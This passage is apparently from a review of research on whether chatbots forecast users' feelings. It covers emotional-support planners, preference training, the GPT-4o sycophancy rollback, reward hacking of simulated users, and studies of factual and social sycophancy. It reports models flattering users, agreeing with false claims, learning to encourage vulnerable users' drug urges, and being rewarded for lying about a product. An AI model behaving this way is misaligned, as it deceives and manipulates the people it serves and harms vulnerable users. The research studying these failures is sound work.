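In the cake example, the speaker's choice depends heavily on the forecast of how the baker will feel. Suppose the baker is a perfectionist who will be pleased by five stars and equally disappointed by anything less, so five stars has a value of 5 and every other rating has a value of 1. The expected value is then 1 after "terrible", 1 after "not amazing" and 3.4 after "great". With the speaker's weights unchanged at w = 0.5, the utilities become 0.39, −0.10 and −0.26, and "terrible" wins clearly. A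 speaker who knew this baker would be blunt, since "not amazing" would be less honest and wouldn't make her feel any better.

Other listeners don't fit the formula, whatever numbers we put into it. The poet with a competition deadline, for example, wants every fault found, but in the formula false praise pleases her exactly as much as true praise, because her feelings depend only on the rating she infers. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a version in which speakers think about the listener's future could explain why being informative is often kind.

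*Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* treats people's politeness as a weighted mix of strategy and convention. To separate the two, the researchers taught people an artificial language in which a polite form's frequency didn't determine how well it worked. In the baseline condition, speakers favoured the form that worked. In ordinary English, the common polite phrase is usually also an effective one, so a language model's use of it could come from strategy or convention.

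### Simulating the user before replying

Some systems more clearly forecast how the listener will feel, because their designers built in that step. Several use the forecast only during training. *HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and *EmoLLM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) use predictions of the user's feelings as a training reward, while *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) uses simulated conversations to produce training examples. Other systems, most of them for emotional support, make a new forecast each time they reply.

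Systems that use lookahead planning usually work with a short list of moves, such as asking a question, reflecting the user's feelings or offering a suggestion. The system predicts where each move would lead, picks one, and then writes a reply that carries it out.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) built an early example, MultiESC, for *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning*. It gives every move a score

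F = g + λh.

The formula adds two terms. The first, *g*, reflects how likely the move is given the conversation so far, which the system learned from human supporters. The second, *h*, is the feedback the system expects from the user if it makes that move, and λ, set to 0.7, controls how much this expected feedback counts.

To calculate *h*, the system considers the six most likely continuations of its own moves over a horizon of two rounds. It predicts the user's feedback after each one and averages the predictions, weighted by probability. For example, if a question has a 0.7 probability of leading to comfort, with a predicted rating of 4, and a 0.3 probability of leading to advice, with a predicted rating of 3, then *h* is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7.

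MultiESC's predictions have some basis in what people felt. It learned from ESConv, a collection of conversations in which people seeking support regularly rated, on a five-level scale, how much their distress had eased. But it predicts the effect of a type of move, such as asking a question, so a gentle question and a prying one would get the same score.

Cheng and colleagues ran the system with and without the forecast. When a user said that friends were mocking his face, the version without the forecast replied that it had dealt with a lot of bullies too. The version with the forecast asked whether he had tried talking to them about it.

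Four graduate students then chatted with both versions while playing people in distress from 128 ESConv conversations. They judged the full version better overall in 46.1% of comparisons and worse in 32.0%, a difference that met only a lenient standard of significance (p < 0.1). They found it clearly better at exploring the user's problem (46.9% to 28.9%) and more helpful in its suggestions (44.5% to 30.5%), but no more empathetic (35.9% to 39.1%).

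The forecast made the system more useful but not warmer, so a judge who rated only the tone of its replies would have missed the benefit. The students were acting upset, and their judgments may differ from those of people who really are.

### Letting the model play the user

Later systems replaced the trained predictor with a language model that plays the user. *Prompt-Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Policy Planning* (2023) introduced this approach for persuading people to give to charity. Its system, GDP-Zero, has a language model write the potential donor's next response, then asks the model ten times how inclined the donor now is to give.

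He, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Planning Like Human*, adapted this for emotional support. Their system, DPDP, uses a small, fast network to pick the next move directly from the conversation. When the network's top two choices are about equally probable, DPDP switches to a slower search through possible continuations.

In the search, GPT-3.5 writes a reply using one move, then writes the patient's reaction and judges how the patient is doing. The program repeats this for other moves, returning more often to those that turn out well. To score a state, it averages ten judgements, counting "feel worse" as −1, "feel the same" as −0.5, "feel better" as 0.1 and "solved" as 1. Comfort therefore counts for much less than a solution. Six judgements of "better", three of "the same" and one of "solved" would give 0.01.

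He and colleagues tested the system on 130 ESConv cases, with GPT-3.5 again playing the patient. Plain prompting solved the patient's problem in 77% of cases, the fast part alone in 90%, and search at every turn in 99%. Conversations averaged 5.1, 3.6 and 2.1 turns, respectively.

The 99% is not believable as a measure of emotional support, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They found that the judge misread the patient's state and ended treatment too early, and they call it unrealistic to resolve someone's problems in two turns. They had people compare replies only from the fast part and an older system, so no one judged what the search added.

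Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the most thorough search in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*. Before each reply, their system simulates whole conversations of up to ten turns. It gives a conversation 1 point if the user's problem is solved, minus 0.001 for each turn, and makes the moves from the best conversation more likely in the next round. A deeper version runs one copy of this process inside another.

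Wang and colleagues compared the planned replies with ones that ChatGPT wrote directly. On ESConv, a judge preferred the planned reply 63.4% of the time with the simpler version and 74.5% with the deeper one. The figure for GDP-Zero was 52.0%, barely better than no planning. The simpler version took 287 seconds to run and the deeper one took 1,033, too long for most people to wait in a conversation.

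The judge was another OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, so these percentages also don't measure how a person would feel. Wang and colleagues note that language models may favour text like their own. When people compared the two versions on 50 conversations, they preferred the deeper one overall. They found it more empathetic but thought the simpler version gave more concrete suggestions. In simulated conversations, both versions solved every user's problem, which probably reflects how the simulated users behaved more than how good the help was.

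All these systems show that a forecast of how the user will feel can guide a reply, because they are programmed to choose replies based on that forecast. It is unclear whether the gains come from predicting users' feelings correctly.

### Gains from wrong forecasts

A forecast can improve a system's choices without being accurate. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) demonstrates this with household chores rather than emotions. In its text-based game, a language model must do tasks such as finding a CD and looking at it under a lamp. For every possible action, the model writes a note predicting what would happen, then rates the action with the note in view.

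Earlier studies of lookahead had usually tested such notes by removing them. That takes away the prediction, but also text about each action that might help in some other way. Chen and Chen instead replaced the notes with placebos, including generic text of the same length, a statement of the action's purpose, and predictions made for other actions. They also tried notes with the true outcome.

Giving three models the true outcomes of actions raised their accuracy on single decisions by 8 to 11 percentage points, while giving them their own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points. The models did use the predictions, since swapping them between actions lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points. But the predictions were either wrong or added nothing new. In one case, a model predicted that it would walk to a bin and find the CD there. It was already at the bin, so the walk would have achieved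 nothing, but the predicted success made that action look best.

Over whole games, the same kind of prediction raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 81.3% to 90.3%. The predictions helped about as much as the true outcomes did (88.8%), even though two thirds of the objects predicted were not there. Notes that only recorded what the model had already seen produced two thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions helped mainly by restating the model's existing beliefs when it had to choose.

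Something similar could be happening in emotional support. When a system simulates a grieving user's reactions to several possible replies, it also writes down that she is grieving, that her sister has stopped calling, and that she didn't ask for advice. This reminder could improve its reply even if the predicted reactions are wrong. A model that simulates the user thanking it for its wisdom makes much the same mistake as the one at the bin. A fair placebo would show the system another user's simulated reactions, or a plain summary of what this user has said.

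Information from outside the model was more useful on single decisions. A small Llama model's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when Chen and Chen gave it predictions written by the larger Qwen model. This makes MultiESC's old-fashioned design interesting, because its forecasts came from a predictor trained on ratings given by people in distress. A chatbot that simulates both sides of a conversation has only its own predictions of how such people would feel.

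## How training on human reactions shapes emotional replies

Most chatbots have no built-in step for simulating the user before they reply, but developers train them on people's reactions, which affects what the chatbots write. In preference training, people compare replies to the same message and pick the one they like better. Developers train a second network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the replies people pick. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable.

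### Two replies to the poet

Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two replies to the poet. The gentle one praises an image and suggests loosening the rhymes. The blunt one calls the rhymes clumsy and the last line a cliché. When raters see both, 70% pick the gentle one. A reward model usually learns scores *r* that reproduce such percentages through the formula

P(gentle preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_blunt − r_gentle)),

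so the gentle reply scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the blunt one. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. Under the standard form of this limit, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β),

where a smaller β allows a bigger change. With β = 0.5, the gentle reply becomes about 5.4 times as probable as the blunt one, so the model writes it 84% of the time.

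Training on raters' reactions to earlier replies has made the model more tactful, so it can respond tactfully to a person who shares a poem without predicting how that person will feel.

The same training could also reward predicting how a person will react. In a hypothetical case, half the poets have a competition deadline at midnight, half have already had the poem engraved, and each poet rates the replies she gets. The poets with a deadline prefer the blunt reply 90% of the time, and the others prefer the gentle one 90% of the time. A model that is always gentle gives poets the reply they prefer in half of all cases, while one that is blunt with the first group and gentle with the second does so in 90%. Training therefore favours anything in the network that distinguishes the two groups, whether that is a prediction of each poet's reaction or just a link between the word "deadline" and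 lists of faults. The link works as well as the prediction until users' circumstances become too varied for a few cues to cover.

### What the ratings reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed a dataset of people's choices between pairs of replies, which Anthropic used in training Claude 2. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict the choices from these features. The statistical model was right about 71% of the time, roughly as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

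Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the features that best predicted which reply people preferred, but people also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

The reward model for Claude 2 had similarly mixed preferences. When users stated a common misconception, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with them above a bare correction 95% of the time. It favored agreement much less often when the correction came with an explanation, though still 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. So part of the 95% was probably due to low scores for curt answers.

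Sharma and colleagues also asked five assistants for feedback on poems, arguments and maths solutions. The feedback became more positive when the user added "I wrote the poem" or "I really like the poem", and more negative when the user said they disliked it. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so preference training wasn't the only cause.

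Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took the validity of the user's claim into account. Their grader, a language model, judged whether each claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. It matched human labels about 92% of the time. They applied it to three collections of human choices:

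| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap (more minus less) | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

People's overall preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The exception was how Chatbot Arena's raters responded to invalid claims about morals or relationships. These raters were real users judging replies to their own messages, whereas HH-RLHF's raters were crowdworkers who imagined having written the request. People plausibly enjoy validation more when it concerns their own conduct, but the comparison can't establish this because the datasets also contain different conversations and their raters received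 different instructions.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on these choices, so they don't know how much sycophancy a gap of ten points would produce. They did train a small Llama model using an automated judge in place of human raters. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they trained one version with written criteria that emphasised the value and another with criteria that suppressed it. The emphasised versions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases and the suppressed ones in 36.9%. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6.0 points. To emphasise it, they told the judge to reward replies that "validate their views".

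The researchers chose the 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment illustrates how a model can learn a supportive manner from a written rule, without anyone reacting to its replies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also collect reactions from the people using a chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

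OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

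An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. That explanation is plausible, but the company changed several things at once and called its analysis an early assessment, so we don't know how much the feedback buttons contributed. A thumbs-up is also an ambiguous record of someone's feelings, because the user may have felt comforted or just been glad to get a working recipe.

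Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already tested this kind of feedback in isolation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Some users, whose background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging these urges. The others rewarded sensible advice.

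Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them and behave properly with everyone else, as in the example with two kinds of poet. Training on the reward led the model to adapt its replies to how different people would react. A habit of agreeing with everyone could not produce this difference.

The model may still not have predicted anyone's reaction, since learning to respond to signs of dependence with encouragement would earn the same reward. Williams and colleagues looked for evidence by giving trained models a private space to reason before replying. They found some reasoning that looked like strategic manipulation, but much more often the reasoning was distorted to justify whatever the training had rewarded.

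Information a model receives about the user after training can also affect how often it agrees with them. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user right before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so the size of the effect in real use could be quite different.

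### Training a model to sound warm

A model can become more agreeable even if nobody rates its replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) demonstrated this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make each one warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two Llama models, to imitate the rewritten replies.

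The researchers tested the models on medical questions, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, before and after warmth training. The training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was largest on medical questions (8.6 points) and smallest on trivia (4.9).

The researchers also added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. In a separate comparison, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief. In one of the paper's examples, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model kindly corrects the user, while the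 warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

Other changes caused by the training don't seem to explain the errors. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

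Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting others, so training a model to write warmly may also strengthen a habit of avoiding contradiction. Their results with sadness, however, could only occur if the model responded to how the user feels, which is at least a simple kind of recognition.

The errors look more like a side effect of a style that sadness makes stronger than the result of a forecast of the user's reaction. A forecast could explain why a model agrees with a sad person, since it might expect her to take a correction badly. It explains less well why the gap also widened when the sad user had expressed no belief, because a wrong answer to a trivia question doesn't spare anyone's feelings. The training data contained no information about how anyone felt after reading a warm reply, so if any of these models did forecast reactions,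 it had learned to do so elsewhere.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Some newer methods make the user's feelings the explicit target. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in conversations with a simulated user. A larger language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user. It had a character, a problem, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the reply would make this user feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the user's next message. The reward for the conversation was

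reward = final emotion score / 100.

The reward for a reply thus depended only on the simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation. On a test with the same kind of simulated user, Qwen's average score rose from 13.3 before training to 79.2 after, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, and Qwen's mathematics score barely changed.

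The best version wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Without this reasoning, the same training method scored only 61.7. Wang and colleagues intended the reasoning to include the likely emotional impact of a reply, though they only instructed the model to consider "emotionally intelligent reply strategies". Predicting the user's reaction could account for the improvement, but so could noticing more of what the user had written.

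The training did involve one real forecast of the simulated user's mood. The best version used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that normally trains an extra network to predict the final reward from the conversation so far, and the reward here was the user's final mood. This network is used to guide training, and the finished chatbot can run without it. A version trained with GRPO, which has no such network and instead favours attempts that turn out better than others at the same task, reached 72.0. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without an explicit forecaster.

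Over training, the model praised the user more and tried more often to identify unspoken concerns. It rarely gave advice throughout, but its advice lowered the user's mood early in training and raised it slightly by the end. The model may have learned when advice is welcome, or how to phrase it for this simulated user.

### Learning to please the simulator

DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both the training and the main test, so a model could score well by learning what raises DeepSeek-V3's scores. If the simulator overestimates how much people enjoy praise, the model will learn to praise too much and still do well on the test. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports a severe case in empathy training with a reward model that rated each reply with a single number.

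Wang and colleagues tried to prevent it by using varied users and having the simulator justify each change in mood. When they tested the trained model on a more reserved simulated user, who revealed less and accepted fewer of the model's approaches, its score dropped from 79.2 to 59.6. A model trained on the reserved user from the start scored only 44.7 on the same test, perhaps because it got too little positive feedback to learn from.

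*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested RLVER on the simulated-user test and the role-plays in EQ-Bench 3, with three other language models as judges.

| Judge | Simulated user, untrained Qwen | Simulated user, RLVER | EQ-Bench 3, untrained Qwen | EQ-Bench 3, RLVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 44.2 |
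| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 | 53.1 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 | 65.0 | 32.1 | 32.0 |

The model still did far better on the simulated-user test than before training, whichever judge was used, so it hadn't merely learned the quirks of DeepSeek-V3. But it hardly improved on EQ-Bench 3. The training seems to help with simulated users built to this design but to transfer poorly to other emotional conversations. Huang and colleagues were promoting a competing method. Neither test involved people, so we don't know how a real user would feel.

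Their own method changes the scoring criteria at each turn, because someone may want reassurance at first and advice later. It learned these criteria partly from 2,800 human choices between replies. Adding it to RLVER raised the EQ-Bench 3 score to 55.9, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge.

Another recent change is to reward each reply for its own effect. A final score can't reveal which reply helped, and a poor reply to a cheerful user may be followed by a high score anyway. *MICA* (2026) therefore uses

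reward for a reply = distance before − distance after,

where the distance measures how far the simulated user's emotional needs are from being met. *EIBench* (2026) similarly rewards replies that leave the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. This comes closer to rewarding accurate emotional forecasts, because the reward depends on what a particular reply does to a particular user. The effect is still whatever the simulator computes.

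### Rating a reply after its consequences

All of these rewards measure a reaction during or just after the conversation, but people may feel differently later. For example, a shopper may be happy with a chatbot's advice about which television to buy, then be disappointed when it arrives. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the rating comes only after that.

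Immediate ratings depend on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence those expectations. In simplified form, the two kinds of feedback are

immediate value = Σₛ b(s) × U(s) and hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) × U(s),

where *s* is a possible state of the world and U(s) is how good it is for the user. The user's beliefs after the conversation are b(s), and P(s) comes from a simulator that doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. Suppose a television lacks the 8K resolution the user needs, but the chatbot has made her 90% sure that it has it. If a suitable television is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the immediate value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1. Training on immediate ratings rewards the lie.

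In the experiments, language models played the users and supplied the ratings for training. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but made the purchases worse. The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained either on immediate ratings or with hindsight. Before learning how their purchases had turned out, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Afterward, they rated the first 2.65 and the second 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first and 23% with the second.

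The tasks were shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, so the study doesn't directly test emotional replies, but it shows that the reward depends on when people are asked for their reaction. If a chatbot calls the clumsy poem a masterpiece, the poet may be happy tonight and humiliated when the competition judges respond. Training on tonight's reaction would teach the model to flatter her, whereas waiting for her later reaction could reward it for mentioning the rhymes.

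Hindsight simulation is harder to apply to feelings than to facts about a product. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulator can make mistakes without giving the chatbot a reason to lie, because those mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. This is true for a television's resolution and largely true for the competition judges' opinion of the poem, but not for the poet's feelings about the reply, because the simulator has to read the reply to predict them. A chatbot could then learn whatever wording makes the simulator predict a good mood. The same risk applies to RLFF-ESC, an emotional support method that Zhang and colleagues compared with EmoLLM, because its rewards come from simulated future conversations.

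## Whether sycophantic models are tracking the user's feelings

Sycophancy seems to show that a model can predict what people like to hear, because human flatterers often can. An employee who praises the boss's golf but never mentions her speeches has probably worked out which compliment she would enjoy. Similarly, a chatbot that calls a clumsy poem a masterpiece can seem to have predicted the poet's delight.

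Flattery can please people without any prediction of how they will feel. Most people like praise, so someone who praised everybody would please most listeners while knowing nothing about them. How the flattery varies would be better evidence. If a model flatters because it predicts that the user will enjoy it, the flattery should depend on what that particular user wants to hear, and it should decrease when the user will never see the reply.

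Whether a sycophantic model is tracking the user's feelings may depend on the type of sycophancy. In factual sycophancy, the model endorses a false claim it would otherwise reject. In social sycophancy, it protects the user's self-image too much, for example by excusing bad behaviour.

### Agreement and praise

If one drive to please caused all sycophancy, making a model agree more should also make it flatter more. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) tested this with simple questions. A user might say they believe 18 − 12 = 5 and ask for the answer. The model can agree or correct them, and in either case it can add "You are brilliant." The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when the user didn't suggest an answer, so it couldn't be agreeing with a false claim out of ignorance.

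They then derived a direction for each behaviour from the model's activations and steered the model along it. In Qwen3-30B, an open model, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Praise and agreement with correct claims each changed by about 1 point or less on average. Steering praise changed praise by 9.3 points and agreement by at most 0.4. Steering was less selective in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where a 38.8-point change in praise came with a 7.9-point change in another behaviour.

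The model also represented agreeing with a false claim differently from agreeing with a true one. The directions for the two were almost the same in the early layers (cosine similarity 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (0.07). When a model repeats the user's "5", its activations may therefore still contain some sign that the answer is wrong.

The praise in this study consisted of stock compliments that the researchers added to replies, and they didn't distinguish deserved from undeserved praise. Their tests on more natural conversations covered only agreement. Still, the result means we can't assume that evidence about one kind of sycophancy applies to another. It is compatible with the earlier finding that a "loving" vector makes Claude both warmer and more agreeable, because a broad direction can overlap with several separate behaviours, as Vennemeyer and colleagues point out.

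### The same false claim from someone else

Agreeing with a user can be reasonable even if their feelings don't matter. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question, A, a probability of 50% and a plausible wrong answer, B, 30%. Suppose also that people are four times as likely to suggest B when B is right as when A is right. If a user suggests B, the odds of A against B change from 5:3 to 5:12, and the model should switch to B. It has made a mistake only if it overestimates how reliable the user is.

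Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that most factual sycophancy happens because models give a user's unsupported word too much weight as evidence. In-context updating is their term for a model revising its answer based on new information in a conversation. They don't claim that models calculate odds correctly when they do this.

Their October 2026 study used four recent models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and the main tests used only questions the model had answered correctly. The researchers then added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option. This sentence either stated the user's own belief or cited a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

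Models followed false claims from all of these sources, but they followed the professor, the textbook and the other credible sources far more often than they followed the user. When the sentence stated how often a source had been right, models followed that source more as the figure rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. A user who said that a lookup tool had returned the answer moved most models nearly as much as a real tool result did.

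The researchers also tested messages in which the user and a credible source supported different wrong options. When a model changed its answer, it chose the source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin. A model inclined mainly to agree with the user would have chosen the user's option more often.

The user's own opinion did have slightly more influence than a friend's opinion that the user reported. This could be slight extra deference to the person in the conversation, or it could be because a secondhand opinion is weaker evidence.

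### When only a grader sees the answer

These comparisons vary who makes the claim, but the user still reads every answer. The model might agree with a professor because the professor sounds reliable, and agree with the user to avoid contradicting them. To separate these explanations, Shapira and colleagues kept the user's false belief in the message and changed who would see the reply.

In one condition, the model was told that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, it was told that only an independent grader would see the answer and the user could never learn it. In both, it was told that the score depended only on whether the answer was correct.

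The user's false claim pushed models towards the wrong option by a similar amount whether or not the user could see the answer. If the models had been agreeing to spare the user embarrassment, they should have agreed less when the user couldn't see it.

This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the reply and had them choose between two ways of earning points. The first option gave 0.8 points if the user received the reply and none otherwise, while the second gave 0.4 points either way. A model that understood who would receive its reply should choose the first option only when the user would see it. The checks showed that the models understood the instructions and could act on them.

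The experiment is good evidence that factual sycophancy doesn't depend on predicting how the user will react to the answer. Preference training could still be a cause. Raters' wish for approval may have led them to reward agreement so often that a model now agrees even when there is no one to please.

### Less sycophantic or more stubborn

A model that rarely gives in to users might be good at recognising bad evidence, or it might just be hard to persuade. To find out which, Shapira and colleagues included questions that the model had first got wrong and had the user or a credible source suggest the correct answer.

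Claude Opus 5 adopted a suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from a credible source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 hardly distinguished between the user and the source, and it also kept its wrong answers when the source was right. The usual kind of test, which uses only the user's suggestions, would make Opus 5 look much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5.

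Half of the suggestions were correct, so these percentages are not rates of sycophancy. The difference between the models might also come from how confident each was in its original answer. For this reason, the researchers also looked at changes within each model. Telling a model not to be sycophantic, or steering an open model away from sycophancy, made it follow the user less often, but also made it follow credible sources less often. The two reductions were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the four commercial models and 0.90 for two small open ones.

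To see whether the two behaviours share machinery, they next removed some of the weights, or parameters, that support sycophancy in the open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers collected 512 sycophantic answers from each model and gave every weight *w* the score

S(w) = average of −w × ∂ℓ/∂w,

where ℓ measures how improbable the model finds a sycophantic answer. The score estimates how much less probable such answers would become if *w* were set to zero. After protecting the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, they set the 1,000 highest-scoring ones to zero, about one in ten million.

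Removing the selected weights reduced the share of answers that changed under the user's influence from 57% to 38% in Llama and from 51% to 29% in Qwen, on the kinds of user statement the researchers had used to select those weights. The models' scores on reading, knowledge and programming tests changed little. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect on the share of answers that changed.

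The models also became less responsive to reliable sources. The table gives the average rise in the log-odds of the suggested answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). A rise of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 270, and a rise of 3.63 multiplies them by about 38.

| Suggestion | Llama | Llama, pruned | Qwen | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
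| Right answer from the user | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The researchers pruned the models without using examples of reliable sources or correct suggestions, so the weaker response to them must come from something they share with sycophancy. The mechanisms overlap but are not identical. When the researchers selected weights using only claims from reliable sources, 30% of the chosen weights in Qwen and 39% in Llama matched the original set. Selecting weights for sycophancy again with different examples gave overlaps of about 70% in Qwen and 85% in Llama, while selecting them for factual recall gave about 1%.

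Together, the experiments suggest that approval-seeking is not the main cause of factual sycophancy. Much of it seems to come from a general tendency to treat claims in the conversation as information, which applies equally whether the claims come from a user or a textbook.

This account fits less well with some tests in which the user gave no opinion about the answer and only expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B." A wish is no evidence that B is correct, yet on held-out questions these wishes changed 58% of Llama's answers and 74% of Qwen's, compared with 57% and 51% for ordinary statements of belief or doubt. The comparison is rough, because the ordinary statements included some challenges to an answer the model had already given. A model might also read "Please let it be B" as an instruction. Still, small models can evidently respond to a user's wishes as well as their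 claims.

A system prompt telling the model to consider whether the user's claim was correct reduced the effect of pleas more than the effect of arguments. Llama's rate fell from 58% to 4% with pleas, but only from 90% to 79% with short arguments. Qwen's rate fell from 74% to 42% with pleas and from 72% to 70% with short arguments. The researchers didn't report results for pleas in the four newer models.

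### What multiple-choice questions leave out

All of these questions required the model to answer with a single letter. If a user believes that the answer is C and it is really A, the model has to choose between them and can't add that C was a sensible guess. People protect one another's feelings largely through such additions, so the format excludes most of the behaviour that would require predicting feelings.

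Someone who gets an exam question wrong also has little at stake compared with the poet who hears criticism of twenty years' work.

Some of Shapira and colleagues' results suggest that social sycophancy depends on different weights from those that help a model defer to a user's arithmetic. They tested whether the pruned models also gave less flattering feedback and more critical personal advice, and found no consistent change. Llama's score for positive feedback, averaged over poems, arguments and mathematics, went from 49.4 to 49.9, and Qwen's rose from 42.2 to 47.9. For poems alone, both scores fell, from 46.4 to 42.9 in Llama and from 42.9 to 32.1 in Qwen. But removing random weights also shifted these scores by a few points, so the smaller changes probably mean little.

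### Protecting the user's face

The standard measure of social sycophancy is based on the sociological concept of *face*. Erving Goffman used the word in 1955 for the positive self-image that a person tries to maintain when dealing with others. Later work on politeness divided it into positive face, the wish for approval, and negative face, the wish to be free from imposition. Telling a poet that her poem is dreadful threatens her positive face, while ordering her to rewrite it threatens her negative face.

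Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, define social sycophancy as preserving the user's face too much. Their test, ELEPHANT, checks replies for five behaviours. Two protect positive face: emotional validation without criticism, and endorsing conduct that others consider wrong. The other three protect negative face: hedged language, suggestions that barely change the user's situation, and accepting questionable assumptions. For example, someone who keeps falling badly on a longboard and has nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A reply that goes straight to tips for building confidence accepts the assumption that fear is the problem.

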